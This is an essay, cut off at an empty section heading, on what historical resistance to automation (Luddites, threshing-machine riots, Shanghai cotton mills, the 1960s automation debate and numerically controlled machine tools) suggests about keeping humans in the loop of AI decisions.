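# What Past Resistance to Automation in Factories, Aircraft and Cars Suggests About Keeping Humans in the Loop

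## The argument from past automation and the terms needed to test it

Automation means giving a machine work that a person did before. It has gone on in factories for more than two centuries, and later in trains, aircraft and cars, and some people have repeatedly argued that a particular role should stay with a human. Many people now argue the same about artificial intelligence and ask for a human in the loop, meaning that a person must take part in each decision or action before it takes effect. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS), notes that people increasingly see human involvement as a necessary safeguard when software helps decide on benefits, credit, jobs or diagnoses. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) want a fixed rule that a human must make the decisions in the riskiest work, such as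 surgical robots and autonomous weapons, though AI may support those decisions.

People who doubt that such limits will last often point to history. Their argument goes like this:

1. In the past, people said that machines should not replace the human in some role.
2. Machines replaced the human in that role anyway.
3. Present calls to keep a human in the loop of AI decisions are calls of the same kind.
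4. So the present calls will not last either.

The conclusion is a forecast, so someone could accept every step and still regret the result, or think the limits worth having for as long as they last. Step 2 can be checked against the historical record, and it is true of some roles but not others. The argument depends mostly on step 3, which is an analogy.

### Who uses the argument, and the reply to it

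The driverless-car company Waymo gives a friendly version of the argument in *Examples of Automation That Raised Eyebrows Before Becoming Mainstream*, from about 2020. It covers lifts, aviation safety technology, automated trains, and driving aids such as cruise control, which Chrysler brought to market in 1958. Passengers hesitated to ride in lifts without an attendant when these appeared in 1900, but features such as a telephone for calling help made them more comfortable. Waymo hopes people will grow comfortable with driverless cars too.

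The argument needs cases of substitution, in which a machine takes over a role so that nobody has to fill it, and only some of these examples qualify. Lifts do, and so do the driverless metros that opened in Kobe in 1981 and Lille in 1983. But Waymo's aviation example is that new technologies helped pilots cut the fatality rate of commercial flying by 83% between 1998 and 2007, and those pilots were still flying the planes. Cruise control did not replace the driver, and Waymo describes Washington's Red Line as automated except for a human driver who controls the doors. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) distinguishes tools that automate a task from tools that work only with a skilled user, such as a stethoscope. A car contains both, since its transmission shifts gear unaided and its safety systems work with the driver. The public came to like tools that work with a user,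 but this is weak evidence that it will accept tools that automate the whole task.

Elon Musk drew the comparison with lifts more bluntly in 2015, in an interview that Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Describes the Future of Self-Driving Cars* transcribed. Lifts once had operators, he said, then engineers developed some simple circuitry, and "the car is just going to be like that". He almost considered autonomous driving a solved problem, a few years away, and thought that people might one day outlaw human driving as too dangerous. He expected regulators to hold out against driverless cars for at least two or three years after the cars had become definitely safer than people, because they would want statistical proof. That prediction is more specific than most versions of the argument, and so easier to check. The comparison with lifts is loose, though, because a lift moves along one line in a closed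 shaft, and Musk himself named road closures, bicycles and children at play as the hard part of driving.

The same history also offers evidence to people who expect slow change. A March 2026 Semafor piece on AI and work noted that telephone companies took at least six decades after the invention of automatic switching to phase out their switchboard operators. The companies thought dialling was too laborious for customers, and operators also passed on messages and knew many callers personally. Step 2 of the argument holds for this case, but the operators' role lasted longer after the invention of its replacement than most operators' careers and most policies do.

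The opposite argument is that a human role can last long after a machine takes over much of its work. People still fly airliners more than a century after the first autopilot. An article in Fortune (2024) makes this argument, describing the autopilot as a tool that assists pilots and calling cuts to the cockpit crew a red line. *AI and Pilots… Can both go together?*, from Malta's air accident investigator, BAAI, likewise predicts that pilots will remain central even as AI turns them into supervisors of increasingly sophisticated systems.

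One weakness of this argument is that what has survived so far may not last. The Fortune article concedes that some of the largest manufacturers think smaller crews are only a matter of time. Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Replace Copilots on Passenger Jets?* reports two decades of research, led by NASA and European Union laboratories, into replacing one of the two pilots with an automated copilot. Both sides also choose their cases, and starting from lifts leads to the opposite answer from starting from airliners, so it helps to ask what the people in each case were objecting to.

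### Four objections

The *capability objection* is the claim that a machine cannot do the job. It is the easiest objection to refute, because demonstrating a working machine is enough.

People who raise the *safety objection* accept that the machine can do the job but argue that it does so less safely than a person, or than a person and a machine together. A machine could be safer than a lone human and still less safe than the two together, so showing that it beats the average driver or pilot may not answer the objection. The experts who warn in Communications of the ACM against taking one pilot out of the cockpit make this kind of objection.

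The *livelihood objection* is that a machine should not do a job because people would lose work, pay or standing. Improving the machine strengthens this objection, because a better machine makes the loss more likely. The objection can end if the people who raise it are compensated, retire or are defeated.

The final objection, the *accountability objection*, is that a person must decide because only a person can answer for the result. Liu and Xu hold that responsibility for what an AI system does must always lead back to human agents, and a perfect safety record would not change that. But this objection can fail in its own way, since it is hard to see what a person is answering for if they cannot change the outcome. Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for constitutional law, asks whether a person's mere presence creates accountability or is largely symbolic.

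In practice people mix these. A union may cite safety when its members' wages are at stake, and a manufacturer may cite it when it hopes to sell a cheaper product. Neither interest makes the claim false, but each is a reason to look for evidence from somebody else. The mixing also affects step 3 of the argument. If people once defended a role by wrongly claiming that no machine could fill it, their mistake is very weak evidence against people who now defend a role because someone must be answerable.

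### Three outcomes

"Machines replaced the human" is also too broad. Sometimes the role disappears, as the lift attendant's and the switchboard operator's did almost everywhere. Sometimes fewer people fill it, as in airline cockpits, which once held five people and now hold two. Sometimes the person stays but does a different job. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) observed that automation over the previous fifteen years had created more and more jobs in which operators had a great deal of responsibility and "very little to do".

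Most of the disagreement comes from cases where crews shrank or jobs changed, because both sides can cite them as evidence. When two pilots fly in a cockpit built for five, one side can say that machines replaced most of the crew, and the other can say that somebody always stayed. Settling the question requires defining in advance whether the human is gone when the last person leaves, when the headcount falls, or when the person loses the power to decide.

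### In, on and out of the loop

The vocabulary for that power comes largely from the military. The blog post *Human In The Loop Required. Or was that On the Loop?* quotes a 2009 US Air Force planning document that predicted people would increasingly move from being "in the loop" of drone operations to being "on the loop", where they would monitor the execution of certain decisions. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), part of the campaign against autonomous weapons, classified robotic weapons by the human's role in their use. With a human in the loop, the weapon delivers force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it selects targets and delivers force by itself, but an operator can override it. With the human out of the loop, it selects targets and delivers force without any human input.

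The same terms apply outside war. A bank officer who must sign before a loan is final is in the loop, while one who watches a system grant loans and can halt it is on the loop. Moving a person from in the loop to on the loop means that an action goes ahead when the person does nothing, where before it would have waited.

A person's formal position may differ from their real one. Human Rights Watch counted some weapons with a human on the loop as fully autonomous because the supervision was so weak. The EDPS makes the same point about offices, where an operator may be formally involved but unable to monitor the system meaningfully. A separate term, *human-presence rule*, means a law, regulation or contract that requires a person to be at or near a machine while it works. Such a rule may leave open what that person can decide.

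The need for speed pushes humans out of the loop. Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying he had never heard anyone argue for letting AI decide on a nuclear launch, or against letting it intercept incoming missiles when there is no time to ask a human. His example of a difficult case between these two was a plane that seems about to bomb South Korea. In such a case, a human may drop out of the loop simply for being too slow, even if all four objections are right.

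### The Fitts list

The best-known attempt to divide work between people and machines dates from 1951. Ten psychologists under Paul Fitts of Ohio State University advised a US government board on the human side of its plans for air traffic control. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) listed eleven abilities. People seemed better than the machines of the day at six: detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant parts, reasoning inductively (from particular cases to a general rule), and exercising judgment. Machines seemed better at five: responding fast and with force, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, deduction and calculation, and doing many things at once.

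The machines' half of the list has hardly aged. The human half has aged badly.

- **Faint signals.** The psychologists pointed out that the eye can catch the flare of a match 15 miles away on a dark night. By the late 1970s there were television cameras that could see with less light than the eye needs.
- **Patterns.** Their example was that you recognise your own car in any light, from any angle, under any amount of dust, and that engineers had built nothing so versatile. A driverless car now has to pick out every vehicle around it under much the same conditions.
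- **Induction.** They reported that nobody had succeeded in building a machine that could reason inductively. Machine learning does roughly this, since it draws general rules from masses of examples.
- **Judgment.** This one is harder to score. The psychologists themselves called it nebulous, and meant by it the use of similar past experience in an emergency that is not quite like any before.

They had cautioned that nobody could foresee what future machines would do, so the fault lies mostly with readers who treated the list as a permanent division between human and machine abilities. Their forecast about staffing was more accurate. They expected people to have "intensive duties" in air traffic control for many years, and 75 years later human controllers still direct the traffic, although several of the abilities that distinguished them from machines in 1951 no longer do so.

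De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, defend the list as a simple theory of what gets automated. A machine takes over a function if it surpasses the human at it, and otherwise automating makes no sense. They also record the main criticism, that people and computers have no fixed strengths, because each new machine changes what the people around it are good and bad at. (Critics call the list MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at", and the EDPS warns of a "MABA-MABA trap", the belief that people and machines will fit together smoothly.) Those sixty years make the switchboard an awkward case for the theory. Fitts and colleagues supply part of an explanation, which is that automatic exchanges had broken down completely under overload at times when, in informed opinion, human operators would have got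 at least some calls through. But the list has no entry for wages, law or blame, so it can help only with the capability objection and some of the safety objection.

The 1951 work makes another claim, outside the list, that bears more directly on present proposals. "Men, on the whole, are poor monitors," the psychologists wrote. People with nothing to do for long stretches grow bored and inattentive and sometimes fall asleep, and they cannot take over sensibly in an emergency unless they have followed the situation up to that moment. The psychologists suggested that machines should monitor people instead. They wanted the idea tested in real workplaces, and the chairman of the committee that commissioned them expected disagreement. If they were right, putting a human on the loop gives that person a task people are badly suited to.

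### Levels of automation

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, divides the range from fully human to fully automatic control into ten levels. At level 1 the human does the whole job. Over the next few levels the computer offers options, then narrows them, then recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its choice if the human approves. At level 6 it goes ahead unless the human stops it in time, which moves the human from in the loop to on the loop. Above that the human learns less and less about what the computer has done, until at level 10 it acts entirely by itself.

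Cars have a shorter scale, from the standards body SAE International:

| Level | Name | What is left for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | All the driving |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Everything except steering or speed |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Watching the road and the system, and stepping in at once |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Taking over when the system asks |
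| 4 | High driving automation | Nothing, within set conditions |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Nothing |

In *Unsafe At Any Level*, Canellas and Haga (2020) say they think it is a serious mistake that the official names of the levels describe only the machine. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver does the rest, chiefly the monitoring that Fitts's group had warned about. They compare this to a team assignment in which only your teammate has seen the instructions, you may have to finish the work at any moment without notice, and any failure is entirely your fault. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it intended the system to do, so the level doesn't measure how the car performs. Sheridan later said that he had never meant such scales to prescribe how systems should be designed.

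A higher level of automation does not necessarily make the remaining human's job easier or safer. "The car drives itself" can be true of both level 2, where the human is still the responsible driver, and level 5, where the human is a passenger.

### What to ask of each case

Before a case can count for or against the argument, some facts about it have to be clear.

1. What exactly did people predict or demand? "No machine will ever land an airliner" is a forecast, and a landing can refute it. "Every airliner must carry two pilots" is a demand, and no landing can.
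2. Who said it?
3. What did they stand to gain or lose? This goes for the makers of the machine as much as for the people it would replace.
4. What enforced it? Waymo's nervous lift passengers had only their own reluctance, which can fade in a few years. A statute or a union contract stays in force until somebody changes it.
5. How long did it hold, and counting from when? The switchboard operators' six decades run from the invention of automatic switching. Counted from the date when exchanges became cheap and reliable, the figure would be smaller.
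6. What ended it, or what keeps it going? If a role vanished soon after a better machine arrived, capability was probably the real issue. If it vanished after a pay settlement, the issue was probably livelihood, whatever people said at the time.

Forecasts that a machine would soon take over need the same treatment, because the people who made them also had something to sell, and many of the forecasts included a date.

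## Textile machinery and the Luddites

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in the name of Ned Ludd, a probably imaginary apprentice who had supposedly flattened his knitting frame with a hammer. Most of the attacks came between March 1811 and the summer of 1812, with later outbreaks up to 1817. "Luddite" now means someone hostile to technology in general, but historians who have studied the Luddites' own letters reject that description of them. Binfield (2004), in *Writings of the Luddites*, describes skilled workers who attacked machines that employers were using to cut wages and make inferior goods. Randall (2006), in *Engines of Mischief*, blames the modern meaning on Victorian pride in industry. Three trades were at the centre of the attacks, and they wanted different things.

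### What the three trades wanted

The framework knitters of Nottinghamshire made stockings on frames that most of them rented. They objected to a new use of an existing machine. Knitters had long made pantaloons on wide frames without dispute, but some hosiers (the merchants who gave out the work) began using these frames to produce flat cloth that was cut and sewn into cheap stockings. These "cut-ups" took little training to make. The knitters thought them a fraud on the buyer, and believed that a charter from Charles II allowed only stockings knitted in one piece and permitted the destruction of frames that made anything else. They also objected to falling piece rates and to "colts", workers who had not served the seven-year apprenticeship that the law required.

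The knitters chose targets that matched their grievances. Early in 1811 they removed the jack-wires from offending frames, which stopped the frames without ruining them. When a crowd broke into a hosier's house at Bulwell that November, it smashed the wide frames and his furniture but left the standard frames alone.

The croppers of the West Riding of Yorkshire opposed machines more directly. They finished woollen cloth by raising its nap and cutting it level with handheld shears that weighed forty or fifty pounds. The gig mill raised the nap mechanically. The shearing frame did the cutting, so its operator needed much less skill and experience. The croppers had fought to keep an old legal ban on the gig mill, and they wanted the shearing frames taken down.

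In Lancashire and Cheshire, cotton weavers targeted the power loom. They tried to negotiate limits on its use with the manufacturers, and attacked the factories when that failed.

### How a slow loom competed with a fast weaver

A good handloom weaver sent the shuttle across the cloth about 65 times a minute, averaged over the working day. The first commercially successful power loom, which William Horrocks of Stockport patented in 1802, did so about 35 times a minute. Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, gives three reasons why it could still compete. A factory could run its looms for 12 to 14 hours a day, longer than a weaver worked at home. It employed women, who cost less than handloom weavers. And from 1803, a separate dressing machine stiffened the lengthwise threads with flour before they went on the loom, which saved the weaver a long interruption and let one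 weaver with an assistant run two looms. Allen estimates that, with these advantages, a power loom could undercut hand weaving at only 33 crossings a minute.

The threshold was so low because handloom weavers had become expensive. Spinning machines had produced so much cheap yarn in the 1780s that weavers were in short supply. Allen calculates that if weavers' pay had stayed at its level of around 1770 relative to a building labourer's, the threshold would have been about 70 crossings a minute, a speed engineers achieved only shortly before 1822. He finds some support for this in Ulster, where wages were low and linen weavers still worked by hand in the 1840s, after the power loom had outcompeted Britain's cotton handloom weavers. Power weaving grew rapidly in Ulster once the Famine had made labour scarce.

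Allen also attributes the earlier mechanisation of spinning to high wages, but Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider contested this in 2019, arguing that hand spinners had earned very little before the machines arrived.

### From restricting machines to protecting them

The ban on the gig mill dated from the reign of Edward VI, who died in 1553. Enforcement was evidently poor, since *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, records London clothworkers complaining about gig mills under Charles I. When the croppers and small clothiers tried to hold employers to the old woollen statutes, the larger manufacturers campaigned for their repeal. Parliament suspended the statutes from 1803 and took evidence on the trade. A committee backed repeal in May 1808, and the Woollen Manufacture Act 1809 repealed the statutes, ending a ban that had formally lasted more than 250 years. Shearing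 frames then spread more quickly, and less than three years after the repeal the croppers were breaking them.

After the worst of the frame-breaking, the knitters also turned to Parliament. In April 1812 they collected over 10,000 signatures within days for a bill to regulate their trade. The House of Lords rejected the bill in July, and Lord Sidmouth hoped that nobody would bring such a principle before the House again.

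Parliament was much more willing to protect the machines. An Act of 1788 already allowed courts to transport frame-breakers overseas for up to fourteen years. The Frame Breakers' Act, which became law by early March 1812, made the offence punishable by death. Byron spoke against it in the Lords. George Coldham, Nottingham's town clerk, who opposed the Luddites, warned that his informants would stop talking if their evidence could lead to a hanging. Randall thinks the Act was useless for securing convictions but, together with the troops, changed the mood in the Midlands. Parliament soon replaced the death penalty with transportation for seven years to life.

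The army did more to end the movement. By May 1812, about 7,000 soldiers were in and around Manchester, 4,000 were in the Midlands and nearly 2,000 were in Yorkshire, and the local militia may have brought the total to 35,000. Magistrates used spies and mass arrests, and mass hangings in January 1813 followed a special court in Yorkshire. Binfield adds that the movement also ended because food became somewhat cheaper, the government withdrew wartime trade restrictions that had closed export markets, and some employers made concessions on wages and on how they used the machines.

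The attacks had some success while they lasted. Nottingham hosiers agreed in March 1811 to pay the old prices for properly made stockings, and the agreement held for a summer. In Yorkshire, most of the small workshops that had bought shearing frames had taken them down or lost them by early April 1812, but the big mills kept theirs. The Luddites attacked Rawfolds mill with hammers and axes, but the owner had fortified the building and stationed soldiers inside, and they lost two men. As long as the big mills kept running, small workshops without shearing frames could not match their prices.

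### What happened to the weavers

Figures from Allen for cotton weaving in Britain, some of them rounded, show how the trade ended.

| Year | Share of cloth woven by power | Power looms | Handloom weavers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780 | – | – | 37,000 |
| 1792 | – | – | 95,000 |
| 1806 | 0% | Hundreds | 184,000 |
| 1812 | 1% | 2,400 | 208,000 |
| 1820 | 10% | 14,000 | 240,000 |
| 1832 | 55% | 100,000 | 227,000 |
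| 1835 | 71% | 109,000 | 188,000 |
| 1845 | 95% | 225,000 | 60,000 |
| 1850 | 97% | 250,000 | 43,000 |
| 1860 | 100% | 400,000 | 10,000 |

Handloom weavers' pay fell before their employment did. Around 1770 a weaver earned about 70% of a building labourer's wage. Between 1793 and 1817, the weavers' "golden age", earnings averaged 93% above that level, which works out at roughly a third more than the labourer's. They collapsed in the 1820s, while the number of weavers hardly changed, and by mid-century building labourers earned three to four times as much as hand weavers. Handloom weaving lasted about as long after Edmund Cartwright proposed a mechanical loom in 1784 as switchboard operating later did after its automation was proposed, but for about the second half of that time it provided a wretched living.

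Economic historians still argue about how long other workers waited to gain from the machines. Allen dates the general rise in real wages (wages adjusted for prices) to around the 1840s. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, think prosperity was probably not widely shared until after 1850, and call conditions in 1830s Manchester appalling. Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson, the best-known optimists, argued in 1983 that workers' real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. Charles Feinstein's 1998 estimates show a gain of less than 15% between about 1780 and the 1850s.

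Much of this depends on which prices to use and whose wages to count. In Allen's figures for Lancashire, building labourers gained steadily and farm labourers hardly at all, while hand weavers fell to bare subsistence. So the optimists could be right about the average worker even though the weavers became poorer. Someone who was 30 in 1812 would have been about 60 when the general rise Allen describes began.

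### Were the objections right?

The weavers who objected that machines threatened their livelihoods were right, but early. Power looms wove only about 1% of British cotton cloth in 1812, so they can hardly have caused that year's distress, and Binfield gives more weight to food prices and lost exports. The number of handloom weavers kept rising until about 1820, so for most of a decade the employment figures would have supported anyone who called the Luddites alarmists. The croppers also had good reason to be afraid, and Randall thinks the shearing frame was bound to destroy their trade entirely. The knitters' case is harder to judge, because weak demand and a glut of rented frames were also cutting their pay.

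The capability objection came up mainly as a complaint about quality, and it had some merit. Binfield accepts that shearing frames could not match hand-cropped cloth, and William Hirst, a Leeds manufacturer, later claimed that Yorkshire cloth made before 1813 could not withstand finishing on a gig mill. Hirst also claimed to have made the first cloth that suited the frames, so he had a reason to disparage earlier cloth. But many buyers would accept cheaper cloth, and the machines improved. Power looms began with coarse calico, moved on to finer fabrics, and by 1860 ran at about 200 shuttle crossings a minute.

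Safety and accountability hardly featured in these disputes. The knitters cared that stockings were honestly made, but they did not argue that only a person could be held responsible for their quality. The Luddites' defeat is therefore good evidence that workers may lose their jobs even when they are right about the threat to their livelihoods, but much weaker evidence about other kinds of objections.

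The knitters and croppers were also asking for the enforcement of rules they believed were already in force, and until 1809 the croppers were right. Because the Luddites were mostly making demands rather than predictions, their defeat does not show that they were mistaken. In *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), E. P. Thompson wrote that he wanted to rescue the cropper and the "obsolete" weaver from "the enormous condescension of posterity". He conceded that their trades may have been dying, but denied that later events should be the only test of whether people had acted reasonably.

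### The threshing-machine riots of 1830

Farm labourers may have been more successful in delaying the threshing machine, which separates grain from its husks. Threshing had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. A horse-driven machine raised output per worker about fivefold, and a water-driven one about tenfold. Riots began in Kent in August 1830 under the name of another invented leader, Captain Swing, and spread to 45 counties, with more than 3,000 incidents. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of that year alone. The army put the riots down, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

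In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether threshing machines had caused the unrest. They located machines using farm surveys and advertisements in 60 regional newspapers, then compared 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 13.6% of parishes with no recorded machine and in 26.1% of those with one. This difference could be a coincidence, so they also compared parishes by soil type. Wheat was the only grain that early machines could thresh profitably, and British farmers preferred to grow it on light soil. Parishes with heavy clay therefore had fewer machines, for a reason unrelated to how rebellious their people were. Those parishes had been about as peaceful as others before 1830, and they had fewer riots once the machines had spread.

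The soil method implies more than six extra riots for each recorded machine, against about 0.4 in the simple comparison. The larger number is hard to take literally because newspapers missed most machines (only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked one had advertised any), so each recorded machine probably represents several. The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size. The link between machines and riots was about a third as strong near manufacturing towns, where labourers could find other work, though that comparison doesn't use the soil method.

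All this is evidence that machines caused riots, but the evidence that riots then delayed machines is weaker. An earlier version of the study reported that the adoption of new technology and the rate of patenting slowed for decades in the areas where people had rioted, but the main text of the 2020 article leaves this result out. Fear of more riots is a plausible explanation for the slowdown, and cheap labour, as in Ulster, could be another.

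### The steam cotton mill in Shanghai

Craft producers in China stopped a factory from opening. Innovation scholar Calestous Juma, who wrote *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016), says craft guilds opposed a steam cotton mill in Shanghai in 1876. Wang's *The Establishment of the Modern Cotton Textile Industry* dates what appears to be the same project to 1877, when a British businessman named Skeggs planned a mill that would weave 600,000 bolts of cloth a year. The first such attempt was in 1868, when the British firm Glover and Company wanted to weave Chinese-style cloth by steam in the city but gave up after firm resistance from the businesses that made it by hand.

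Shanghai's first lasting mill began production only at the end of 1889, 21 years after Glover's attempt. India had begun its modern cotton industry in 1854 and Japan in 1867. Desmet, Greif and Parente (2018), in *Spatial Competition, Innovation and Institutions*, argue that the incentives of craft guilds help explain why China industrialised nearly two centuries after England.

Wang thinks handicraft resistance explains only part of the delay, and his account of the 1880s supports this. Chinese officials wanted a mill under their own control, and their backing offered a way to suppress the handicraft opposition. In 1882 the court gave their company a ten-year monopoly, which barred everyone else from starting a new mill. One of its managers had lent the shareholders' money to private banks, and when a financial crisis hit Shanghai in 1883, the company could not get it back. Construction later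 stopped for four years. Guild resistance can hardly explain that stoppage, though it does explain the failures of 1868 and 1877.

Keeping the mills out of China did not protect hand spinners, because yarn came in by sea. Between 1867 and 1894, China's yearly yarn imports rose from 1.46 million to 21.4 million taels of silver, with much of the yarn coming from Indian mills. Hand spinners in the treaty ports, the cities open to foreign trade, suffered first. Hand weavers in some areas benefited from the cheap yarn for a time, as English weavers had a century earlier.

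## Machine tools, robots and the staffing of factories since 1950

The Luddites feared for particular trades, but in the 1950s and 1960s some Americans began to argue that machines would soon do nearly all work, and Congress set up a commission on the issue. Factories automated a great deal over the following decades, but more slowly than the forecasters expected, and some companies that tried to remove people quickly had to bring them back.

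### The automation alarm of the 1960s

In a 1957 lecture, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of artificial intelligence research, said that the world already contained "machines that think, that learn, and that create". Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) remarks on how much these well-informed men expected within about ten years. For example, they predicted that a computer would be world chess champion by then, but a computer did not beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997.

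Simon went further in 1960, when he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. He reprinted the forecast in a book in 1965, so the deadline was either 1980 or 1985. The forecast was wrong for both dates, since in the mid-1980s General Motors had robots that could not reliably paint a car.

Another essay by Simon from 1960, on whether machines would manage the corporation of 1985, has proved more accurate. He argued that a machine's ability to do a job does not determine whether a machine or a person does it. He expected employers to use machines where they had the greatest advantage over people, and to leave the rest to people. That remaining work, he thought, would be flexible thinking, the flexible use of eyes and hands, and walking to wherever these were needed. This described factory work over the next few decades fairly accurately.

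The most famous document of the period is a memorandum that the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent to President Johnson in March 1964. According to Dissent's *The Triple Revolution*, a foundation official, a science writer and an economist prepared the memorandum, and the signatories included the civil rights leader Bayard Rustin and the socialist writer Michael Harrington. The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The committee thought cybernation would give almost unlimited output with less and less human labour.

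As evidence, the committee noted that output per hour had risen by more than 3.5% a year from 1961 to 1963, faster than before. Official unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5% in the 1960s, and the committee thought that over 8 million people actually wanted work, about twice the official count. It attributed only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962 to private industry's own efforts. It concluded that if cybernation spread to services as well, the private sector would not create a significant number of jobs in the coming years.

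The committee asked for the planned expansion of cybernation, with a guaranteed income for everyone, and rejected proposals to slow the machines down. It did not want to keep people in roles that machines could fill. Its memorandum is therefore a forecast that machines would replace workers, a change the committee would have welcomed on the right terms.

### What the commission said, and what happened

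Congress created a national commission in August 1964. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books wrote that its job was to "exorcise the specter of technological unemployment". The commission's members included the economist Robert Solow, the car workers' leader Walter Reuther and Thomas Watson of IBM. Watson dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers because IBM sold them.

*Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the report of the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, rejected the idea that a glut of productivity was about to make employment obsolete. "Technology eliminates jobs, not work," it concluded. It accepted that productivity growth in the private economy had risen from 2% a year in the 35 years before 1947 to about 3.2% a year since, but it blamed high unemployment on weak demand.

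If each hour of work yields 2.8% more every year, the same output needs fewer hours, and if the labour force also grows by 1.9% a year, there are more people to employ. To keep unemployment steady, output then has to grow by the sum of the two rates, less a little for the slow decline in working hours. The commission put the required growth at more than 4% a year. Output grew by only 2.4% a year between 1953 and 1960, and unemployment rose. Unemployment fell after 1960, when output grew by about 4.5% a year.

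If machines had made less educated workers unemployable, a boom would not help them much, but if the problem was weak demand, they should gain the most, because employers hire them last. Congress cut taxes in early 1964, and in 1965 unemployment among workers with eight years of schooling or less fell from 7.6% to 5.9%, while the rate among college graduates fell from 1.5% to 1.4%. By the time the commission reported, in February 1966, the overall rate was 3.8%, according to Conversable Economist (2014). The memorandum had also warned that unemployment among Black Americans could not be expected to drop substantially. The rate for nonwhite workers fell from nearly 10% in 1964 to 6.4% in 1969.

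The Vietnam War accounted for some of this, as the commission acknowledged. But the memorandum's forecast about private employment was also far off over a longer period. Private employers outside farming added roughly 13 million jobs between 1964 and 1975, even though 1975 was a year of deep recession.

The commission's projections were too optimistic. It assumed 3% unemployment in 1975 and expected 88.7 million people to be in work, but about 86 million were, and unemployment was 8.5%. It never denied that particular groups had suffered. Coal mining had lost 46% of its jobs in seven years, and the number of farmers and farm workers had fallen from 8.2 million to 4.8 million between 1947 and 1964. Reuther and four other members regretted that the report lacked urgency. The commission was closer to the memorandum in its remedies than in its diagnosis. Its remedies included a minimum income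 and public jobs for people who could not find other work.

### Two ways to automate a machine tool

While this debate went on, engineers were automating one of the most skilled jobs in the factory, that of the machinist. Machinists traditionally used cranks and levers to guide machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, which cut metal to shape. They judged the cut by touch, sound and sight. A car plant could afford a special machine for each operation because it made thousands of the same part. Machine tools mostly made small batches, so an automatic one had to be able to switch from one part to another. Engineers solved this by storing the tool's movements on a tape, which could be changed for each part.

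*Social choice in machine design* (Noble, 1979) describes two ways of making the tape. In *record-playback*, which General Electric and a few smaller firms developed in 1946 and 1947, a machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded its own movements. Playing the tape back repeated the machinist's work to produce copies. *Numerical control* required no first part and was meant to do without the machinist's skill. A programmer turned the engineering drawing into a mathematical description of the part, then a path for the cutting tool, and finally hundreds or thousands of coded instructions.

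Numerical control began with John Parsons, a Michigan manufacturer of helicopter rotor blades, who sold the idea to the US Air Force in 1949. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) demonstrated the first machine in 1952. Few companies wanted one. In 1955 the Air Force rewrote its budget for stockpiling machine tools to specify numerical control, when the only complete example was in MIT's laboratory. It then paid to install and maintain more than 100 numerically controlled machines in its contractors' factories. The military spent at least $62 million on the technology between 1949 and 1959.

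### Noble's argument about control

Noble, a historian then at MIT, asked why numerical control won. His best-known answer is that managers wanted to take control of production away from machinists. A machinist who set the speed of the cut also set the pace of work, and workers in American machine shops had a long history of deliberately limiting output. General Electric started its automation project soon after the largest strike in its history, and kept the project secret. When the company showed record-playback to potential customers, one of them asked for "something that will do what we say, not what we do". A General Electric engineer who had worked on both systems told Noble that record-playback left control with the machinist, while numerical control gave it to management, adding, "and why shouldn't we have it?"

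Other methods that relied on the machinist also failed to catch on. Rough Type's *The politics of programming* cites Noble's account of Specialmatic, a system with keys and dials that let machinists program the machine on the factory floor.

Noble did not think control was the only reason. He accepted that the Air Force wanted complex shapes cut along four or five axes at once, which record-playback could not do. Numerical control was also expected to save more on the jigs and templates that hold work in place and guide the tool, and subsidies attracted manufacturers. He explained that he stressed control because other accounts usually left it out. These concessions make his argument harder to refute but also weaker than it first appears. If record-playback could not make the parts that the Air Force, the main customer, wanted, the Air Force would probably have rejected it however obedient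 the machinists were.

His evidence is stronger on how managers used the machines afterwards. He asked two managers at a plant in Connecticut why operators did not write their own programs, and they replied that the work was too difficult. When he pointed out that the operators could already read the coded tapes, the managers admitted that they did not want operators to write the programs.

### What happened on the shop floor

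The plan to do without skilled operators mostly failed, by Noble's own account. Drills wandered, cutters wore down, castings varied and programs contained mistakes, so somebody had to keep adjusting the machine, and a crash could wreck a very expensive one. Many manufacturers first put unskilled people on the new equipment, then saw the error and upgraded the job.

Operators also kept some control over the pace because they could override the programmed speed with a dial. In some shops they set it at 70% so uniformly that people called this the "70 percent syndrome". Managers responded by programming the machines to run at 130% or by locking the dials. When the dials were locked, operators still stood at the machines but could not correct them, and the quality of the parts suffered.

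A state-owned weapons factory at Kongsberg in Norway used the same types of machine as a General Electric plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, but gave its operators more control over them. At Lynn only supervisors and programmers could edit the programs. If a program failed on a night shift, the machine was likely to stand idle until morning. At Kongsberg the operators edited programs routinely, and a programmer told Noble that "the operator knows best". A powerful union there had negotiated a say in new technology, which Noble warned was unusual even for Norway. Since the equipment was much the same in both places, the operator's authority in the loop depended on the employer and the union.

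### Replies to Noble

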